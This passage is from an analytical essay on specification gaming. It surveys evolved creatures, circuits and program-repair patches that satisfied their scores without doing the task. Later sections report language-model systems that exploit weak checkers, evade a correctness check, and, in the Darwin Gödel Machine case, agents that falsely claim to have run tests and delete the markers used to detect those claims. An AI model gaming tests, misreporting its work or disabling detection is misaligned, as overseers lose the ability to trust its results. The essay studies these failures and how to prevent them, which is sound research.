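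Krčah then changed the fitness function to measure the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A static tower now scored nothing, because its bottom block stayed where it was. Some of the creatures that evolved next were extremely tall, and their jumps appeared to have improved almost tenfold. When Krčah watched them, he saw a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top, like a head. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air and gave it a score of roughly the pole's length.

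Sims had measured jumping by the greatest height of the creature's lowest part, whereas Krčah tracked one particular block. If Sims meant whichever part is lowest at the time, the somersault would score almost nothing on his measure, because the head is near the ground while the foot is in the air. The two measures agree for any creature that stays upright, so a designer picturing an ordinary jump would see no difference. The faulty-test view gets some support from this, since a better measure was available. But to prefer it for the right reason, Krčah would have had to think of a creature that gains height by turning upside down.

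### Simulators that gave the wrong answer

Sims designed the score for swimming more carefully. The version he published used the greatest distance from the starting point, to avoid rewarding creatures that swam in circles. It also gave extra weight to speed in the final part of the test, to avoid rewarding a single push at the start. These precautions did not protect against errors in the simulated physics.

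Lehman and colleagues report that Sims's simulator at first used Euler's method, which advances the world in small time steps and treats velocity and acceleration as constant within each step. The error this causes is easy to work out for a body part that swings back and forth on a spring. Let $x$ be its position, $v$ its velocity, $\omega$ its angular frequency and $\Delta t$ the time step. Then

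$$x_{n+1}=x_n+v_n\,\Delta t,\qquad v_{n+1}=v_n-\omega^2x_n\,\Delta t$$

The part's energy is proportional to $E=v^2+\omega^2x^2$. Substituting the two updates gives

$$E_{n+1}=(1+\omega^2\Delta t^2)\,E_n$$

A real spring without friction would keep its energy constant, but here the energy grows at every step. With a step of one thirtieth of a second and a slow swing of $\omega=1$, it grows by about 3% in a second, which a viewer would hardly notice. With $\omega=15$, a little over two swings per second, it grows by 25% at every step and about 800-fold in a second.

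Sims's swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the accumulated integration errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. His jumpers exploited a bug in collision handling that threw a creature into the air if it knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way. Sims patched both faults, and his published simulator used an integration method that estimates its error and shortens the time step when necessary.

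Later simulation software had flaws too. Taylor and Massey re-implemented Sims's system on ordinary PCs with off-the-shelf physics engines, and their paper, *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* (2001), warns of deficiencies in the engines and pitfalls in using them. During the development of NERO, a video game in which players train evolving robots, the robots learned to walk straight up walls by wiggling, which exploited a little-known bug in a commercial game engine. Once the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls as intended.

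Nick Cheney and his colleagues found a fault in their simulator when they evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, the simulator used a coarser time step for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with only a few cells, and at this coarse step their bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a force that no muscle had supplied, and the robots vibrated their way across the floor. The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

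Such a fault appeared in programs evolved to stop an aircraft on a runway. Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, wanted many different programs for this job, because a system that takes a majority vote among several versions can survive a fault in one of them. The aircraft hooks onto a cable that unwinds from two drums, and the program sets the pressure on the drums for every 10 metres of cable. It has to handle aircraft that weigh 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms and arrive at 30 to 100 metres per second.

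Each program's fitness score was the sum of its penalties over a set of simulated landings, so a perfect program would score zero. One penalty depended on where the aircraft stopped, and was heaviest if it ran past 335 metres. The others were for a force above 360 kilonewtons on the cable, a deceleration above 2.8 g for the pilot, and a force on the hook beyond what the airframe could take.

Feldt expected evolution to need many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could not find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator.

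Two accounts of this story give different mechanisms, though Feldt is an author of both. Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, say that the programs produced forces too large for the computer to store, and that these numbers rolled over to zero. A force of zero does no damage, so the program received a perfect score. Feldt (2002), in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*, says that in a particular state of the simulation the programs returned "not a number", the value that computer arithmetic uses for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. The simulator did not handle this value correctly.

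The second version is closer in time to the experiment and fits the software better. The programs used floating-point numbers and the simulator ran in Java, where an oversized floating-point number becomes infinity rather than rolling over to zero. The value "not a number" could also explain the missing penalties. A test of whether "not a number" is greater than another value always returns false, so code that penalises forces greater than 360 kilonewtons would not penalise it. The two versions may be compatible, because subtracting infinity from infinity gives "not a number".

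The exploit was so effective that the whole population soon used it. Feldt says he found the fault by tracing a single simulated landing. He fixed it, checked the simulator for others and restarted the experiment. His published results look much more like those of a hard problem. On 10,000 test landings, 80 evolved programs succeeded 87% of the time on average, with the best at 96% and the worst at 64%.

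The original fault does not seem careless. Other researchers in Feldt's department had already used the simulator, and he had translated an existing version into Java. But each of his published runs bred 1,000 programs for 200 generations and tried each program on 25 landings, or about 5 million simulated landings. A controller written by an engineer would be unlikely to output an undefined number mid-landing, but random changes to arithmetic formulas can easily produce one, so earlier users had probably never run the simulator with controllers like these.

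Physicists working with William Punch had a carbon model that failed twice under evolutionary search, for a similar reason. They wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow carbon cage. The fitness function was the energy that the model assigned to an arrangement, with lower energy scoring better. The physicists had vetted the model well, but it assigned very low energies to arrangements with every atom at the same point.

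Lehman and colleagues do not give the model's formula, but a common textbook one, the Buckingham potential, shows how this can happen. It gives the energy of two atoms at distance $r$ as

$$E(r)=A\,e^{-Br}-\frac{C}{r^6}$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive constants fitted to a material. The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. At ordinary distances the formula works well. As $r$ approaches zero, though, the repulsion levels off at $A$ while the attraction grows without limit, so the energy falls towards minus infinity. A simulation that starts with atoms at realistic distances and moves them gradually downhill in energy may never find this out, because a barrier of high energy lies in between. An evolutionary algorithm can simply place two atoms on the far side of it.

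When the physicists asked why the genetic algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the model had not detected the case. The physicists gave up after one patch, which makes this the clearest failure of repair among the simulator cases, although two rounds are too few to show that a third would also have failed.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

*Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2007) replaced the human expert with an evolutionary algorithm in designing systems of several lenses. It used evolution strategies of the older kind, which mutate lists of numbers and select among the results. Lens designs are usually scored on how small a spot they focus light into. Earlier work with a different optimisation method had identified two families of designs as probably the best possible, and the evolved system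 beat them by a factor of two. The design satisfied the equations of optics but was absurd because, according to Lehman and colleagues, one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

The design met the formal specification, and no simulator had failed. The problem that Gagné and colleagues were optimising had no rule against a lens as thick as two buses are long. Once someone sees the thickness in the design, adding an upper limit is an easy fix.

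In another project, Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues tried to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. Their score was a standard criterion in geology that depends on how the waves align. Evolution produced layouts with very high scores, and the team was delighted until an expert looked at them. The layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and the expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data would accept them. The gap between score and purpose is much harder to close here than in the lens problem, where an engineer can limit thickness in one line. Experts can judge whether a layout looks like real geology, but they have no formula for it.

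The same problem occurs in physical experiments, which suggests that simulation is not the only cause. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor, but large capacitors are difficult to put on a chip. Layzell wanted a steady 25-kilohertz signal from ten transistors and no capacitors. He used a genetic algorithm to set a board of programmable switches that could connect the transistors in any combination. The computer built and measured every candidate as a real circuit.

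The fitness function was

$$\text{fitness}=\begin{cases}a+k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}}-\left|f_{\text{target}}-f\right|\right) & \text{if } f>60\text{ Hz}\\[6pt] a & \text{if } f\le 60\text{ Hz}\end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the average strength of the output and $f$ is its average frequency, over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart. The lowest and highest sampled frequencies are $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, so $f_{\min}/f_{\max}$ is 1 for a perfectly steady signal and smaller for an erratic one. The term in brackets is largest when the frequency equals the target, and $k$ is a constant that converts frequency to volts. With the equipment's calibration, a steady signal at 25 kilohertz added 3 to the score.

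The term $a$ rewarded any strong output, even noise. Layzell included it deliberately, because transistors oscillate only under precise conditions that chance almost never produces. In preliminary experiments that rewarded only oscillation, the search had no partial successes to improve on. Rewarding amplification let it make progress before any circuit oscillated.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their signal was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The waves were steady enough to earn a good score over the 2 milliseconds of sampling, which is about 50 cycles at the target frequency. Copper tracks on the circuit board, connected to an open switch with a very high resistance, served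 as the aerial. The same arrangement made the output voltage of many failed circuits rise when someone held a hand nearby.

A rule requiring the circuit to generate its own signal would have excluded the radio, but nobody had written one. Other evolved circuits depended on the laboratory in ways even harder to foresee. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current could leak to ground through it. Some oscillated until a soldering iron on a nearby bench was disconnected from the mains. Shielding the board against radio waves would not remove the dependence on the soldering iron.

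Bird and Layzell presented the radio as a discovery and did not try to repair it. They described it as a circuit that had evolved its own sense organ, and compared it with an electrochemical "ear" that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. The circuit was still specification gaming by the standard of the original task. They also pointed out that tighter constraints would have made the circuits easier to understand but would have ruled out the unconventional designs that made the method attractive.

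### Ofria's replication test

Charles Ofria's digital organisms had no fitness function to exploit, but they evolved a way past a test that he had added. He wanted to know how organisms cope with high mutation rates. This was hard to answer because they could improve either by becoming more robust, so that mutations did less harm, or by performing computational tasks, which the system rewarded by running their code faster so that they copied themselves faster. To study robustness alone, Ofria tried to block every mutation that raised the replication rate.

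Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured how fast the mutant replicated alone in a test environment. The system deleted mutants that replicated faster than their parents and returned the rest to the population, so replication rates should never have increased.

Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, while the inputs in the normal environment varied. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test inputs, so they looked slower than their parents and passed the test. Back in the population, where the inputs were different, they replicated faster than before.

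The organisms did not need to understand the test to evolve this behavior. Mutations are random, and occasionally one makes replication depend on an input. The test eliminated fast mutants that lacked this dependence and let those that had it multiply, so it selected for organisms that behaved differently during the test.

Ofria next drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the normal environment, so that organisms could not recognize the test by its inputs. This reduced the problem, but replication rates kept rising. The surviving organisms had evolved to use the random inputs to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of not doing it during the test and therefore passing.

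A toy calculation shows why that gamble pays. Suppose an ordinary organism's descendants double in number once a day, and an organism that always performs the task doubles twice a day. A mutant that performs it with probability $p$ passes the test with probability $1-p$ and then averages $1+p$ doublings a day. If there are no further mutations to trigger new tests, its expected number of descendants after $t$ days is

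$$(1-p)\,2^{(1+p)t}$$

After ten days an ordinary organism has 1,024 descendants. A mutant with $p=0.5$ has an expected 16,384, even though half of such mutants die in the test, because it takes that risk once and replicates faster every day afterwards. A mutant with $p=1$ has none. In this example the most successful value of $p$ is about 0.86, which gives around 56,000 expected descendants, and it moves closer to 1 as the time between tests gets longer.

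Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and having the system remove, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. This replaced the separate test as the safeguard.

The faulty-test view explains the first test well, since its fixed inputs were an oversight. The second test is harder to dismiss as faulty. Its inputs matched the real conditions, which is what most people would ask of a fair test, but one short trial cannot measure a behaviour that varies from trial to trial. Ofria succeeded when he measured replication in the environment where the organisms lived, which he could do because his software had access to every organism's history. An engineer whose system will operate outside a simulation may have no such record.

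### Which exploits needed a neural network

Several of these systems contained neural networks, so the cases are relevant to the opacity view only if we consider what each exploit depended on.

| Case | Neural network? | What the exploit depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling towers | Yes, a small one | A tall, rigid body |
| Sims's fast swimmers | Yes, a small one | Rapid twitching and integration errors |
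| Krčah's static towers | Yes | A tall body |
| Krčah's somersaulting poles | Yes | A long pole and one kick |
| Feldt's aircraft brake | No | An undefined number in the simulator |
| Punch's carbon atoms | No | A gap in the energy model |
| Gagné's thick lens | No | A missing limit on thickness |
| Layzell's radio | No | Nearby computers and a stray aerial |
| Ofria's organisms | No | A difference between test and normal life, then chance |

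The nodes in Sims's networks could compute sums, products, sine waves and other functions, so the networks resembled small dataflow programs more than today's networks. A tower would still have fallen over without a network. The somersaults may have needed some control of the joints. The swimmers certainly needed something to make their parts twitch, but a single sine wave could have done that.

In *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, Krčah (2008) likewise evolved bodies together with the neural networks that controlled them. The static towers that evolved did not use a controller. The somersaulting creatures needed one push at the right moment, which a timer could have triggered.

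Lehman and colleagues collected an anecdote about a 1997 tournament in which students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinitely large board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output units used an exponential function, which let it name very distant squares. It evolved to open with an extremely distant move. The opposing programs enlarged their internal boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The exponential output made the move possible, but the weakness was in how the opponents handled memory, and any program that could name an equally distant square would have beaten them the same way.

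## Programs that passed the tests without doing the task

The best-documented failures of genetic programming come from automated program repair, which uses one program to fix bugs in another. Researchers in this field have also rechecked a list of reported successes and counted the genuine ones, which gives a failure rate that anecdotes about creatures and circuits cannot provide.

### How GenProg looks for a repair

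Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of New Mexico introduced GenProg in 2009. It takes a faulty C program and its tests. At least one test fails because of the bug, and the tests that pass record behaviour that a repair should preserve. GenProg changes the program at random, favours variants that pass more tests, and stops when one passes them all.

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) describes the version of GenProg that other researchers later re-examined. Each candidate is a patch, stored as a list of edits. An edit deletes a statement, inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the same program, or replaces a statement with such a copy, and the three kinds are equally likely. GenProg never writes a new statement, because its designers assumed that a program usually already contains the code needed to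 repair it.

GenProg mostly edits code where the bug is likely to be. It gives a weight of 1 to statements that only failing tests execute, 0.1 to statements that both failing and passing tests execute, and 0 to statements that no test executes. The fitness function counts the tests that a patched program passes, with the originally failing tests counting double. To save time, GenProg first runs only a sample of the originally passing tests, then runs the full suite on the patches that do best. Langdon, who keeps a bibliography of genetic programming, records ten parallel runs per bug, each with a population of 40 and at most ten generations.

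This design gives the search little guidance. If a program has nine passing tests and one failing test, the unpatched version scores 9 out of 11. A patch that passes everything scores 11, and one that fixes the bug but breaks another test scores 10. A patch that still fails the tenth test scores at most 9, however close it is to a fix. The search may therefore do little better than trying patches at random.

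The weights also concentrate GenProg's edits on the statements whose deletion is least likely to break a passing test. If only the failing test executes a statement, deleting that statement cannot change the result of any passing test.

### Repairs that satisfied only the tests

In *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013) describes an early case in which he and his colleagues ran GenProg on a small web server. The server had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. The five tests covered functions such as fetching the index page, but none of them used POST. GenProg's patch removed POST altogether. When the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a high-quality repair.

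MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. A full test of sorting needs two conditions. If the program receives a list $x$ and returns a list $y$, then

$$y_1\le y_2\le\dots\le y_n\quad\text{and}\quad y\text{ contains exactly the items of }x$$

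The tests checked only the left-hand condition. The other is easy to write, so this case fits the faulty-test view well.

Another set of tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in a file. One variant deleted the file and output nothing, and the comparison counted this as a match. Lehman and colleagues add that the deletion also gave perfect scores to the other programs in the population, including many that were plainly broken. In a third project, a limit on processor time was supposed to catch infinite loops, but GenProg produced programs that slept forever, using almost no processor time.

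Weimer blames the tests for much of this. Some tests in large open-source projects have flaws that are obvious without running a search, such as one that passes only if the current date is before 31 December 2012. He recommends asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass a given test. His rule of thumb is that a repair is only as good as the weaker of the repair technique and the test suite.

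### What became of the 55 repairs

Le Goues and colleagues wanted a fair sample of real bugs, so they searched the histories of eight open-source programs for versions in which developers had made a failing test pass. They found 105 defects in 5.1 million lines of code, with 10,193 tests. They reported that GenProg repaired 55 of the defects, at an average cost of $7.32 in rented computing time per repair. The result won a bronze award in a 2012 competition for human-competitive work (SIGEVO, *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair*, 2014).

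Test coverage varied widely between programs. The web language PHP had 8,471 tests, about one for every 120 lines of code. Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, had 63 tests for 2.8 million lines, about one for every 45,000.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, downloaded the patches and reran the tests. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output on every test, and correct if it also removed the defect. GenProg had a plausible patch for 18 of the 55 defects and a correct one for 2.

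They found similar results for two related tools. RSRepair makes the same kinds of edits as GenProg but chooses them by random search, and AE searches deterministically. They also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It can delete a statement or block, force a condition to always be true or false, or make a function return early.

| System | Defects attempted | Reported as repaired | With a patch that really passed the tests | With a correct patch |
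|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | not applicable | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as the other systems on both counts, though it never had more than 1,700 candidate patches to try for a defect. This makes sense because 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were equivalent to deleting a single statement or block, or to inserting a single return or exit. The patches often looked more complicated, so readers could easily have missed the equivalence.

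For 37 of the 53 defects that GenProg repaired wrongly, none of the patched programs gave the right output even on the tests, but faulty testing software accepted them. In the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program reported that it had finished normally, and did not check the image it produced. The script that ran the PHP tests was written in PHP, and GenProg's software ran it on the patched version of PHP. A patch that broke PHP badly enough could crash the script, and the software counted some crashes as passes. Weimer had described this PHP fault two years earlier.

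For the other 16 defects, the patches passed the tests fairly and were still wrong. Typically, one test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, and the patch removed the feature. One patch left its program unable to decompress ordinary files. Another deleted a faulty check for oversized numbers in libtiff and reopened a known security hole that could let a remote attacker run code.

Qi and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, because co-authors Long and Martin Rinard had developed competing repair systems. But their verdicts are easy to check, since they supplied a test that exposes the defect for every incorrect GenProg patch. They also note that for 36 of the 105 defects, developers had deliberately changed what the program did, so there was no bug to fix. That makes 2 out of 105 a harsh measure of GenProg's ability, but it does not affect the finding that only 5 of the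 110 patches that passed the tests were correct.

The pattern also appears in Java programs from a different benchmark. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (Durieux, Martinez and colleagues, 2015) tested Java versions of GenProg and Kali, along with a third tool, on 224 bugs, and together the tools produced patches for 47 of them. Qi and colleagues cite an early count from this project, in which only 8 of 42 plausible patches were undoubtedly correct.

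### Better tests, and then no patches

In the GenProg cases that Lehman and colleagues describe, closing the loopholes eventually led to proper repairs. Qi and colleagues tried the same remedy on the benchmark. They corrected the testing software, added tests that exposed each incorrect patch, and reran GenProg on the defects where it had gone wrong. It produced 13 new patches, all incorrect, for two defects. When they added two more tests and reran it, GenProg produced no patches.

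A simple model helps to explain this. Suppose a search tries patches at random and stops at the first one that passes the tests. Let $c$ be the share of possible patches that are correct, and $w$ the share that pass but are wrong. The chance that the search returns a correct patch, if it returns any, is

$$\frac{c}{c+w}$$

If the search is eight times as likely to find a wrong program that passes the tests ($w$) as a correct one ($c$), the program it returns is wrong eight times out of nine, however long it runs. Better tests reduce $w$ but don't increase $c$. If $c$ is zero, a perfect test suite makes the search return nothing instead of a wrong program.

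GenProg's search space seems often to have contained no correct patch. Qi and colleagues report that the search space of another system, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but only 3 of these patches were also in GenProg's search space. They also suggest that GenProg's search was too inefficient to find correct patches even where they existed. Both explanations could be true. A related system, Prophet, which learned from human-written patches what successful repairs tend to look like, produced correct patches for 14 defects on the same benchmark.

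This only partly supports the faulty-test view. Bad testing software explains 37 of the 53 wrong repairs, and careful people could have found those faults, since Qi and colleagues did. But fixing the tests stopped the gaming without producing the repairs the designers wanted.

The results also suggest that specification gaming does not require a powerful search. GenProg's search was weak, and a program that could only remove code matched it. Wrong patches that passed the tests were easier to reach than correct ones. A more powerful search could have helped if it had made correct patches reachable and the tests had been good enough to distinguish them from wrong ones.

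### Tests that the search never used

A patch that passes the tests used to create it may have been fitted to those tests alone. Machine-learning researchers guard against this by evaluating on data held back from training. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) applied the same idea to program repair in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*

The researchers collected 998 faulty programs students had submitted in a first-year programming course. The six assignments were small, such as finding the median of three numbers, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated the other, mostly with software, to exercise every branch of a correct solution. GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (an earlier name for RSRepair) used one set to find patches, and the researchers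 then tested the patched programs on the other.

The patches were unlikely to raise the share of held-out tests that a program passed. For programs that already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break a test as to fix one. Tests that covered more of the program led to better patches, as did using the instructor's tests instead of the generated ones. Trimming unnecessary edits from a patch did not help.

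The students faced much the same problem as the software. When they submitted a program, an automatic grader told them how many tests it had passed but not what the tests were, and their grade depended on that number. Their fixes also tended to do better on the instructor's tests than on the held-out ones, and the tools did no worse than the students. Some students may have misread the assignment and written a wrong solution in good faith, which is a different fault from deleting a feature. The comparison still suggests that the number of tests passed is a poor guide for any problem-solver that has little other information.

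Smith and colleagues chose small programs because they needed many examples with two thorough test suites, and they warn that their results may not carry over to large software. Qi and colleagues partly fill that gap by studying large, mature programs. Together, the two studies show that wrong patches were common and that GenProg's well-known failures were not rare exceptions.

### EURISKO and the rule that took credit

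The variant that deleted its answer file raised its score by interfering with the scoring. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had met a similar problem about three decades earlier with EURISKO, a program that searched for new concepts in fields such as mathematics and for winning fleets in a war game. EURISKO used heuristics, rules of thumb written as short pieces of code, which it could modify and add to. Each rule had a numerical worth that rose when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery, and EURISKO prioritized rules with a high worth.

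In his accounts from the early 1980s, Lenat reports that H59, a newly created rule in EURISKO, quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. He eventually found that whenever EURISKO made a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO's rules could alter any part of its code, including any safeguards, so Lenat made a small core of the program that the rules could not change.

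EURISKO had no neural network and used no gradient, and a person could read its rules. H59 is therefore an unusually clean case, but it is thinly documented. The account comes from Lenat, who wrote the program, and it identifies the rule and explains how it worked. Lenat did not release EURISKO's code in his lifetime, so other researchers could not repeat the run, and the many later retellings add no independent evidence. His first-hand anecdote is credible, but it does not show how often such rules appeared.

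### When a language model proposes the changes

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, cannot modify the evaluation function that scores its candidate programs, which is the kind of protection Lenat had to add. The user supplies this function, along with a description of the problem and a simple starting program. Language models then propose changes to the program, and AlphaEvolve builds on the versions that score well.

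Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied how 11 outside mathematicians used it over three months. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments on their own research problems and published several papers from the results. Bäuerle and colleagues call specification gaming a frequent failure pattern in this work. In one case, a program defined a new type of list and redefined its length, so the evaluation function used a false number. The program did not alter the function, which accepted the list's length without checking it.

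The developers had tried to prevent this by compiling a catalogue of common loopholes from earlier use. A language model checked each new experiment against the catalogue before the search began. Users could also run a quick test of an evaluation function before starting a run that might last days. The check caught many known problems, but new ones still emerged during the search. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The mathematicians learned to start with short exploratory runs, examine the results, and restart with a better specification.

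The study fairly tests the faulty-test view, because competent people looked for loopholes before they knew the results. They closed some in advance and others only after seeing an exploit. Repeatedly fixing the tests evidently can work, since several projects led to published mathematics, although one user complained about the effort. The study does not report what share of the 2,300 experiments went wrong, because it relied mainly on interviews and discussion logs. Bäuerle and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, which gives them little reason to exaggerate the problem.

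Some users needed to reward partial success, as Layzell had done with his oscillator. One was looking for the smallest number of hyperplanes, the higher-dimensional equivalent of planes, that would slice every edge in a set. A score based only on complete solutions couldn't show whether the search was getting closer. The user suggested counting the edges sliced, but worried that slicing 99% of them was a very different problem from slicing them all. The development team's answer was to set a high penalty for each missed edge.

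The penalty for missing an edge is high enough if it is greater than the penalty for adding a hyperplane. Suppose each hyperplane adds 1 point to the score, each missed edge adds $p$ points, and the lowest score is best. Any missed edge can be sliced by adding one more hyperplane. If $p$ is greater than 1, doing so always lowers the score, so the best-scoring solution slices every edge. If $p$ is 0.1, dropping a hyperplane that is needed for fewer than ten edges lowers the score, so the best-scoring solution may miss a few edges. The designer can prove that the substitute score has the right optimum here, but no such proof is available for most of the tasks in these cases.

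Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and also found it adept at exploiting weak checks. One task, which Terence Tao has described, asked for a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. Computers store most distances only approximately, so the checking program accepted distances that agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners at almost the same point. For any point $P$ and two corners $A$ and $B$,

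$$|PA-PB|\le AB$$

so if $A$ and $B$ are closer together than the checker's tolerance, they count as equally far from everything. The remedy was to use exact arithmetic, or to calculate guaranteed bounds on the error and score each candidate on the worst case. A tolerance that is harmless for corners a person would draw becomes a loophole once the search can choose the corners.

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had a more public failure in February 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer used language models and evolutionary selection to write faster versions of the small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The company announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times on common operations. Within days, outside users found that one program with a claimed speed-up of about 150 times was about three times slower than the original. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code's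 memory handling that let some programs avoid the check for correct results. Outside users were able to discover the error because these programs, like the GenProg patches, were available for other people to run.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, evolves coding agents by having them rewrite the code around a fixed language model. Some agents falsely claimed to have run tests. To reduce these claims, the researchers added a score that used markers in the agents' logs to detect them. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the code that produced the markers, which disabled the detection without solving the original problem. As with H59, the candidate could alter the record that determined its score.

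Systems such as AlphaEvolve select programs without using a gradient, but they are much weaker evidence than GenProg about learners without neural networks, because a trained language model proposes every change. GenProg can only delete and copy existing statements, so its exploits come from random edits and selection. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human code, including tests and tricks for getting round them, and may also have been rewarded for passing tests in further training. Bäuerle and colleagues attribute the ingenuity of AlphaEvolve's exploits to the language models that write its changes. A random edit would be very unlikely to produce a new type of list with a false length.

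An exploit in one of these systems could therefore come from selection, from tendencies the language model acquired in training, or from both. To tell these causes apart, researchers could give the same task and evaluation function to a search that makes random edits, and also have the language model write programs without selection. If the programs written without selection already contained the exploit, selection would have contributed little to it.

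## Tabular reinforcement learning and the mathematics of proxy rewards

The causes of a failure are easier to separate in a tabular learner because it has no neural network. If the environment is small enough, a designer can also calculate exactly which behaviour is best for a given reward. If that behaviour is unwanted, the cause must be the reward rather than a simulator bug or incomplete training.

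### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance on a bicycle and then to ride to a goal. The rider sensed the angle of the handlebars and how fast they were turning, and the angle, angular velocity and angular acceleration of the bicycle's tilt. They divided these five measurements into 6, 4, 6, 6 and 4 intervals, which gives 3,456 possible states for the balancing task. In each state the rider had nine actions, combining three ways of turning the handlebars with three ways of leaning.

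They described the states as "input neurons", but the network had no hidden layer and exactly one input neuron was active at a time. Each weight was therefore the stored value of one action in one state, so the learner was in effect a table with 31,104 entries.

The learning rule was Sarsa(λ). It works like Q-learning, except that it updates an entry using the value of the action the agent takes next rather than the highest value available. The λ means that each correction also adjusts the entries for recent moves, making smaller changes for older moves.

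An untrained agent that steers a bicycle at random will almost never reach a distant goal, so it learns very little from a reward for arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore used shaping, which adds small rewards for progress. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

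A simplified version of the reward shows why the agent gained by circling. Suppose it earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer to a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away. Each lap of a circle with a 30-metre radius takes it about 60 metres closer and about 60 metres further away, so it earns about 60 points. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points and ends the ride. Seventeen laps earn more, and the agent can keep circling. If it also lost 1 point for each metre it moved away, a lap would earn nothing.

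Randløv and Alstrøm also pointed out that circles of a certain size are physically very stable for a bicycle. An agent that was still learning to balance may therefore have had a reason to ride in circles besides the reward. The simulated physics was sound, and a real cyclist rewarded in the same way would also benefit from circling.

### Shaping that a loop cannot exploit

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards are safe. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state, such as a higher number for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the usual reward plus

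$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a sufficiently higher potential and pays when it moves back.

Over $n$ steps, from state $s_0$ to state $s_n$, almost all the terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1, and a loop that returns to its starting state adds zero. With discounting, a single lap can add a small positive or negative amount, but as $n$ grows, $\gamma^n$ shrinks to zero and the total approaches $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. The total is the same for an episode that ends, provided the designer gives the final state a potential of zero. Every plan from the same starting state therefore receives the same extra amount, so the ranking of plans does not change.

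For the bicycle, $\Phi$ could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, the agent then earns a point for every metre it moves towards the goal and, unlike under the original reward, loses a point for every metre it moves away.

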